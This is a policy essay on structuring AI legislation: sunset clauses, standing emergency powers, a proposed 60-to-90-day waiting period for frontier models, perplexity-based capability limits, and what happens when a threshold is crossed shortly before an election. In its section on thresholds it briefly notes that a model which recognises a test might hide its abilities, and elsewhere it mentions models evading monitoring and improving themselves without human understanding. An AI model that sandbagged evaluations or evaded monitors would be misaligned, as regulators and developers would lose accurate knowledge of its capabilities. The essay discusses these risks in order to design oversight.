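A legislature can require a review of a law without making the law expire. California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to change the scope of SB 53, and companies keep their duties even if the legislature does not act. But the legislature may well ignore the advice, as British ministers often did with the Climate Change Committee's recommendations. Guaranteeing a vote on the recommendations would make the review harder to ignore.

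Another option is to keep the expiry date but move it away from elections. Congress instead tends to move deadlines to just after them. The House's July 2026 stopgap funding bill would have run to 4 December, according to CBS News' *House passes short-term bill to punt government funding fight past midterm elections*, and the one that eventually passed runs to 11 December. This spares members a shutdown during the campaign. But Kalra (2026), in *Congress Punts Government Funding Fight Until After the Midterms*, expected a broader budget deal to depend on the election result, and by December the Senate had too little time to pass its remaining bills separately.

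The 2015 act first expired even though the midterms were thirteen months away. The more immediate problem was that its expiry date was also the last day of the budget year. An AI law could expire at the end of April in an odd-numbered year, when Congress is in session and the next federal election is eighteen months away. But every renewal of the 2015 act has been part of a spending bill, and there might be no such bill in April. Congress could let the law run until the end of the year if it had not voted on renewal by the end of April.

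The third alternative is for a law to continue unless the legislature votes to end it. The European Commission's power to update the AI Act works this way. It lasts five years and then renews automatically for another five, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object at least three months before the end. The next deadline for objections is around the start of May 2029, a month before the European election, and the power will continue if campaigning prevents a vote.

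Congress could not copy this exactly. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot cancel a government action without giving the president a chance to veto the cancellation. But a US law could guarantee a quick vote on repeal after three years, under rules like those of the Congressional Review Act. Sceptics would get a chance to end a law that wasn't working, and a single senator could not end it by delaying a vote.

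### Sunset clauses and the four tests

A sunset clause can help an AI law to be ready before the decision window opens, because it may win the last few votes needed to pass it. It does not speed up the work after the vote, such as hiring auditors and writing rules. An early expiry date may even slow that work, since companies have less reason to spend two years building a compliance system for a law that may end in three.

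The law can apply without a new vote only if a technology with the dangerous ability arrives before the law expires. The table shows how likely the law is to expire first, assuming a constant monthly chance of arrival from the day the law takes effect.

| Length of the law | At 2% a month | At 0.15% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 48% | 95% |
| 5 years | 30% | 91% |
| 10 years | 9% | 84% |

At the faster rate, a three-year law has almost an even chance of needing renewal before it has served its main purpose. At the slower rate, which is close to what the expert panel's answers imply, even a ten-year law will probably need renewal at least once. Legislators who don't know which rate is right have good reason to choose a longer term, or a law that continues by default.

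A sunset clause makes a law less likely to survive a change of government. A president can end an expiring law by vetoing its renewal, but has to get a repeal through Congress to end a permanent one. If Congress passed an AI law in 2027, a one-year limit would leave the decision on renewal with President Trump, while a two-year limit would allow the president who took office in January 2029 to end the law within months.

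The main argument for sunset clauses is that they make elected politicians accountable by forcing them to decide again once they know more. But the 2015 act suggests that politicians can meet a deadline without reconsidering anything. Congress has extended the act three times, each time in a bill about something else, and the public has never learned how most senators would vote on Paul's amendment. With a separate vote on the amendment, the public would have found out, and both sides would have learned whether there was anything left to bargain over.

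## Powers that can be used without a new law

Every extension of the 2015 cyber act required another vote in Congress. A legislature can avoid having to vote during a crisis by debating a power in advance and letting officials use it once a stated condition is met.

Powers that already exist in law shorten lead time because most of the work on a safeguard can be done before an emergency. The first duties under New York's RAISE Act will begin about 22 months after a legislator introduced the bill. Once a legislature has passed the law and an agency has written the rules and hired the testers, officials only have to confirm that a model is dangerous, sign an order and check that the company obeys, which might take three weeks. The total work is the same, but the government can make the final decision much later.

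In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term "Off Switch" for all the laws, technology and institutions that governments would need to have in place to halt dangerous AI development. They expect that a halt will eventually be necessary, but think that even people who disagree should want governments to be able to call one. Political support is harder to win than this suggests, because a government with an off switch is more likely to use it, which gives opponents of a halt a reason to oppose the switch too.

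A standing power can be discretionary or mandatory. Congress could say that the Commerce Secretary *may* delay a model that fails a test, or that the company *must* wait 60 days before releasing it. Discretion lets officials deal with cases that lawmakers did not foresee, but it also lets them do nothing. A mandatory trigger prevents inaction, but how well it works depends on the condition that sets it off.

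### Powers that governments already hold

Under the Public Health Service Act, the US health secretary can declare a public health emergency after consulting health officials. The act sets no minimum number of cases or deaths. The secretary has to tell Congress within 48 hours. The declaration lasts 90 days and can be renewed any number of times. It allows emergency grants and, if the president has also declared an emergency, looser rules for hospitals paid by public health insurance.

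The US health secretary declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 31 January 2020, when the country had confirmed fewer than ten cases. Acting early achieved little at first, because Congress had left the health department's emergency fund almost empty and the declaration could not make up for the lack of tests.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president several powers over industry. Title I lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. President Trump invoked the act on 18 March 2020 but did not use it to make General Motors produce ventilators until 27 March. Section 705 lets the president demand information. Officials must first define the purpose of the inquiry and make sure no reliable source already has the data. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

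President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their most capable models. President Trump ended the reporting by revoking Biden's order but did not change the act, so a later president could demand the same information without asking Congress. Section 705 of the act lets officials learn about a dangerous training run but not stop it. Critics also doubted that a law on defence production covered routine reports about commercial AI. Most of the act, including Section 705, is temporary. The renewal that Congress passed in 2018 ran until 30 September 2025, and any use after that date depends on a further renewal.

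The European Union has a trigger for AI. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must then test the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law:

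1. It drafts the change and consults experts from the member states.
2. It sends the final text to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
3. Either body can block the change within three months, and can extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

This procedure takes three to six months, plus drafting time, far less than the 38 months it took to pass the AI Act. But the Commission can use it only to move the threshold or add ways of measuring a model, not to create new duties such as a waiting period.

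American banking law has a stricter trigger. In the 1980s regulators let insolvent savings banks stay open, which added to losses that cost taxpayers more than $100 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with a rule called *prompt corrective action*. If a bank's own capital falls to 2% of its assets, regulators have 90 days to close it or put it under new control, unless they document that another course would work better. The rule made delay harder, but it did not prevent large losses after 2007. Congress's auditors found that a bank's capital often fell only after other signs of trouble had appeared, so the rule took effect late.

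### Amodei's plan

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a US law for companies at or near the AI frontier that would combine automatic duties with powers officials could use at their discretion.

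| Part of the plan | When it applies | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally | Nothing, because the duty is automatic |
| Embedded evaluators with access much like an employee's | All the time | Whether the company's precautions are adequate |
| Testing by the government or licensed firms | Every frontier model | Whether the risk is acceptable, and if not, whether to block training, internal use or release |
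| Waiting period | A model with significantly greater capabilities | Whether to extend the first 60 to 90 days |
| Capability thresholds | A model reaches one without matching safety and security | Whether the safeguards are good enough to proceed |

During the waiting period, a company could not use the new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

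Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei does not want the public to rely on such promises, because one company that did not do the same could endanger everyone.

The wait would slow AI progress by months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait that starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to an AI model. This wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay at only two or three days, which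 is probably a slight underestimate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are this small because researchers could keep working with their previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

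These estimates all rest on one group's model of AI progress, and Lifland warns that they are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, the wait would not move the decision into another presidential term. A two-month wait would delay arrival from September to November 2027, when President Trump will still have more than a year in office. The main benefit for a government would be time to test each model before the company builds on it.

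The agency could lengthen the wait, but competition with China limits how far it could go. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up a third to four-fifths of that lead if Chinese companies did not also slow down. Amodei would protect the lead with stricter export controls on chips. Lifland doubts that any American lead is long enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement.

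The plan also has to become law before it can save any time. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, who expects the administration to veto any AI regulation. Another professor in the article, Shobita Parthasarathy, thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

### Limits tied to a measure of ability

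On the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits that AI companies would agree on among themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that companies should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, considers this a fancy way of having no limits.

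Altman and Brockman suggest measuring ability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a text has N words and that the model gave the correct next word probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Its loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that gave two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. A lower number means better prediction. Companies would need to test their models on the same text for the numbers to be comparable.

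Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity figures even though competitors could use them to see where it stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a better basis for limits than computing power, because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

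In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool but raises three objections to using it as a limit. One is that loss is measured after *pretraining*, when the model has learned to predict text, so it misses what the model gains from *reinforcement learning*, when it practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

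Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan works for a competitor, but the examples are hard to dismiss because they concern OpenAI's own models. They weaken the case for using perplexity as the only trigger, though it could still be one of several. Kaplan suggests tracking perplexity alongside a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

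### The charge of regulatory capture

The White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The worry is that leading companies would write rules that only they can afford to follow. In September, CBS News had reported that Sacks held developers responsible for making their technology safe and thought fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

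Anthropic would benefit from parts of the plan. The government would stop Chinese companies from copying its models, and a large company can absorb the cost of embedded evaluators more easily than a small one that has just reached the frontier. Other parts are harder to explain as self-interest. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection from regulation would normally ask for the opposite. The waiting period would also treat rivals fairly evenly. If one company finished a model in March and another in May, and both had to wait 75 days, the second would still be two months behind.

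Congress could test Sacks's suspicion by changing details of the bill and seeing whether Anthropic still supported it. For instance, Congress could pay for newer companies' evaluators.

### Two early steps

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh recommends two preparations that would be useful whichever limits a government eventually chose.

The first is to build up knowledge inside government. Marsh wants a two-year joint select committee of Congress to investigate how AI could rapidly improve itself and how the country should prepare. It would have the best-informed members of both chambers, its own staff, access to classified material and the power to compel testimony from company leaders. Government departments could borrow experts from universities and charities, or recruit a reserve of AI specialists under the Defense Production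 Act. Marsh admits more expertise could also help officials write bad rules or take control of the industry, but considers this a minor risk.

Congress can create a joint committee without the president's signature. A committee formed in January 2027 would finish in January 2029, in time to brief a new president. It would be more useful if it also published an interim report in its first few months, since AI could be dangerous well before 2029.

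The second step is to prepare to verify an international agreement. The United States and China would each need to know that the other was not training models in secret. Marsh suggests a registry that records the location and owner of each advanced chip. Officials could use Section 705 to find the chips inside the United States, and intelligence agencies could look for large data centres abroad.

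Marsh also wants engineers to develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Companies could then keep earning money during a halt, so they would have less reason to resist it. The equipment does not exist yet, and fitting it would take a few thousand trained installers and auditors. The registry could start almost immediately, but the equipment might not be ready if AI arrived in 2027.

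### A threshold crossed six weeks before an election

Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 on models that could greatly speed up AI research. On 26 September 2028, six weeks before the presidential election, a company finishes training such a model. The table compares a version of the law that lets the Commerce Secretary order a 60-day wait with a version that starts the wait automatically. The dates for the testers and the secretary are assumptions.

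| Date | Discretion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September | The company reports its test results and can start using the model for research | The company reports its results and must keep the model out of research on future capabilities |
| 3 October | Government testers send their findings to the secretary | Government testers confirm the results, or end the wait if the company made a mistake |
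| 17 October | After hearing from the company, the secretary orders a wait or does nothing | Nobody has to decide anything |
| 7 November | Election | Election |
| 25 November | Any wait has three more weeks to run | The wait ends unless the testing agency extends it |
| 20 January 2029 | A new president takes office | A new president takes office |

If the secretary has discretion, the company can use the model for at least three weeks, and the secretary has to make the hardest decision in the middle of the campaign. A president who cared only about winning would probably tell the secretary to wait until after 7 November, because share prices are at stake.

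Under a trigger, the wait would take effect unless the president intervened, and the president could truthfully tell investors that the law required the wait. The testers who judge whether the model crossed the threshold would then face the political pressure. Lifland thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still poor. These disputes would at least concern a narrower question than whether to restrain a major company during an election.

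Both laws' waiting periods would end before the new president's inauguration, the 60-day one on 25 November and the 90-day one on 25 December. If the agency extended the 60-day wait by another 90 days, it would end on 23 February, giving the new president about five weeks to decide.

A budget dispute could also interrupt the testing. The fiscal year starts on 1 October, five days after the company's report, and a government shutdown could put the testers on furlough. Congress could pause the waiting period during a shutdown so that it doesn't expire while they are away.

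### Thresholds that go stale or can be gamed

Any fixed threshold will eventually catch harmless models or miss dangerous ones. Companies also have a reason to stay just below it, as Kaplan fears they would if the threshold were based on perplexity. A model that could recognise a test might hide its abilities.

A threshold would be harder to game if it combined several measures, or if officials could also act on models that fall below it but worry them for other reasons. The European Commission can already classify a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, even if the model used less computing power than the threshold.

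Lifland would rather limit the total computing power each company uses for AI research than block models that reach a certain level of ability. Inspectors could measure computing use without agreeing on whether a particular model was dangerous. But the limit would have to be lowered regularly as algorithms improved, and companies would argue about what counted as research.

A cautious threshold also delays some safe models. In a hypothetical example, two out of ten models are dangerous. A strict trigger stops both, along with three safe ones, while officials with discretion stop one dangerous model and no safe ones. The trigger is the better choice if stopping the second dangerous model matters more than avoiding three unnecessary delays. That is much more likely if the delay is 60 days than if it is two years. Congress could therefore make a short delay automatic and require officials to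 decide on any longer one and give their reasons.

### Officials who decline to act

An automatic wait deals with inaction only for its first 60 or 90 days. After that, someone has to act to keep it in place, and the president can usually replace an agency head who wants to extend it. The banking rule partly solves this by requiring regulators who leave a failing bank open to put their reasons on record. An AI law could similarly keep a model on hold until the agency published its reasons for releasing it.

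Congress could also require the testers to send their findings to Marsh's joint committee at the same time as to the Commerce Secretary. A secretary who ignored the findings would then know that members of both parties had read them. Embedded evaluators would provide another source of information if the official testers came under pressure.

These measures make a president's refusal to enforce the law more visible and let a state or a court respond sooner, but they cannot force a determined president to enforce it.

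### Emergency powers that are abused or never end

The US government can already restrict AI companies with little explanation. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them. An official with a broad power to block training could use it to punish a company that had criticised the president, or to help a competitor.

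Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. At a minimum, the government would have to tell the company which test its model had failed, give it a few days to reply, and let a court review the order quickly. A trigger protects better against favouritism than discretion does, because two models with the same results face the same wait.

Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. The Covid-19 declaration lasted until May 2023, and one on opioids from October 2017 was still in force more than seven years later. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president must renew an emergency every year, and both chambers are supposed to consider ending it every six months. For over forty years they hardly ever did. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 45 years later. In 2019 both chambers voted to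 end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. In practice, Congress needs a two-thirds majority to end an emergency the president wants to keep.

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed reversing this in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The president could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet and vote, within a week or two. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two months. Each further two-month extension would need a majority of 60%, then 70%, then 80% every time after that, so a president could not keep the power for long without support from the opposition.

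Ackerman's rule would suit a halt on the whole AI industry, which would be very costly and would give the president great power over the economy. It would work badly for a single dangerous model, because after a little over four months, 31% of legislators could release the model even if its safety had not improved. Congress could apply the rule to industry-wide halts and keep an individual model blocked until it passed the test it had failed, with a right of appeal to a court.
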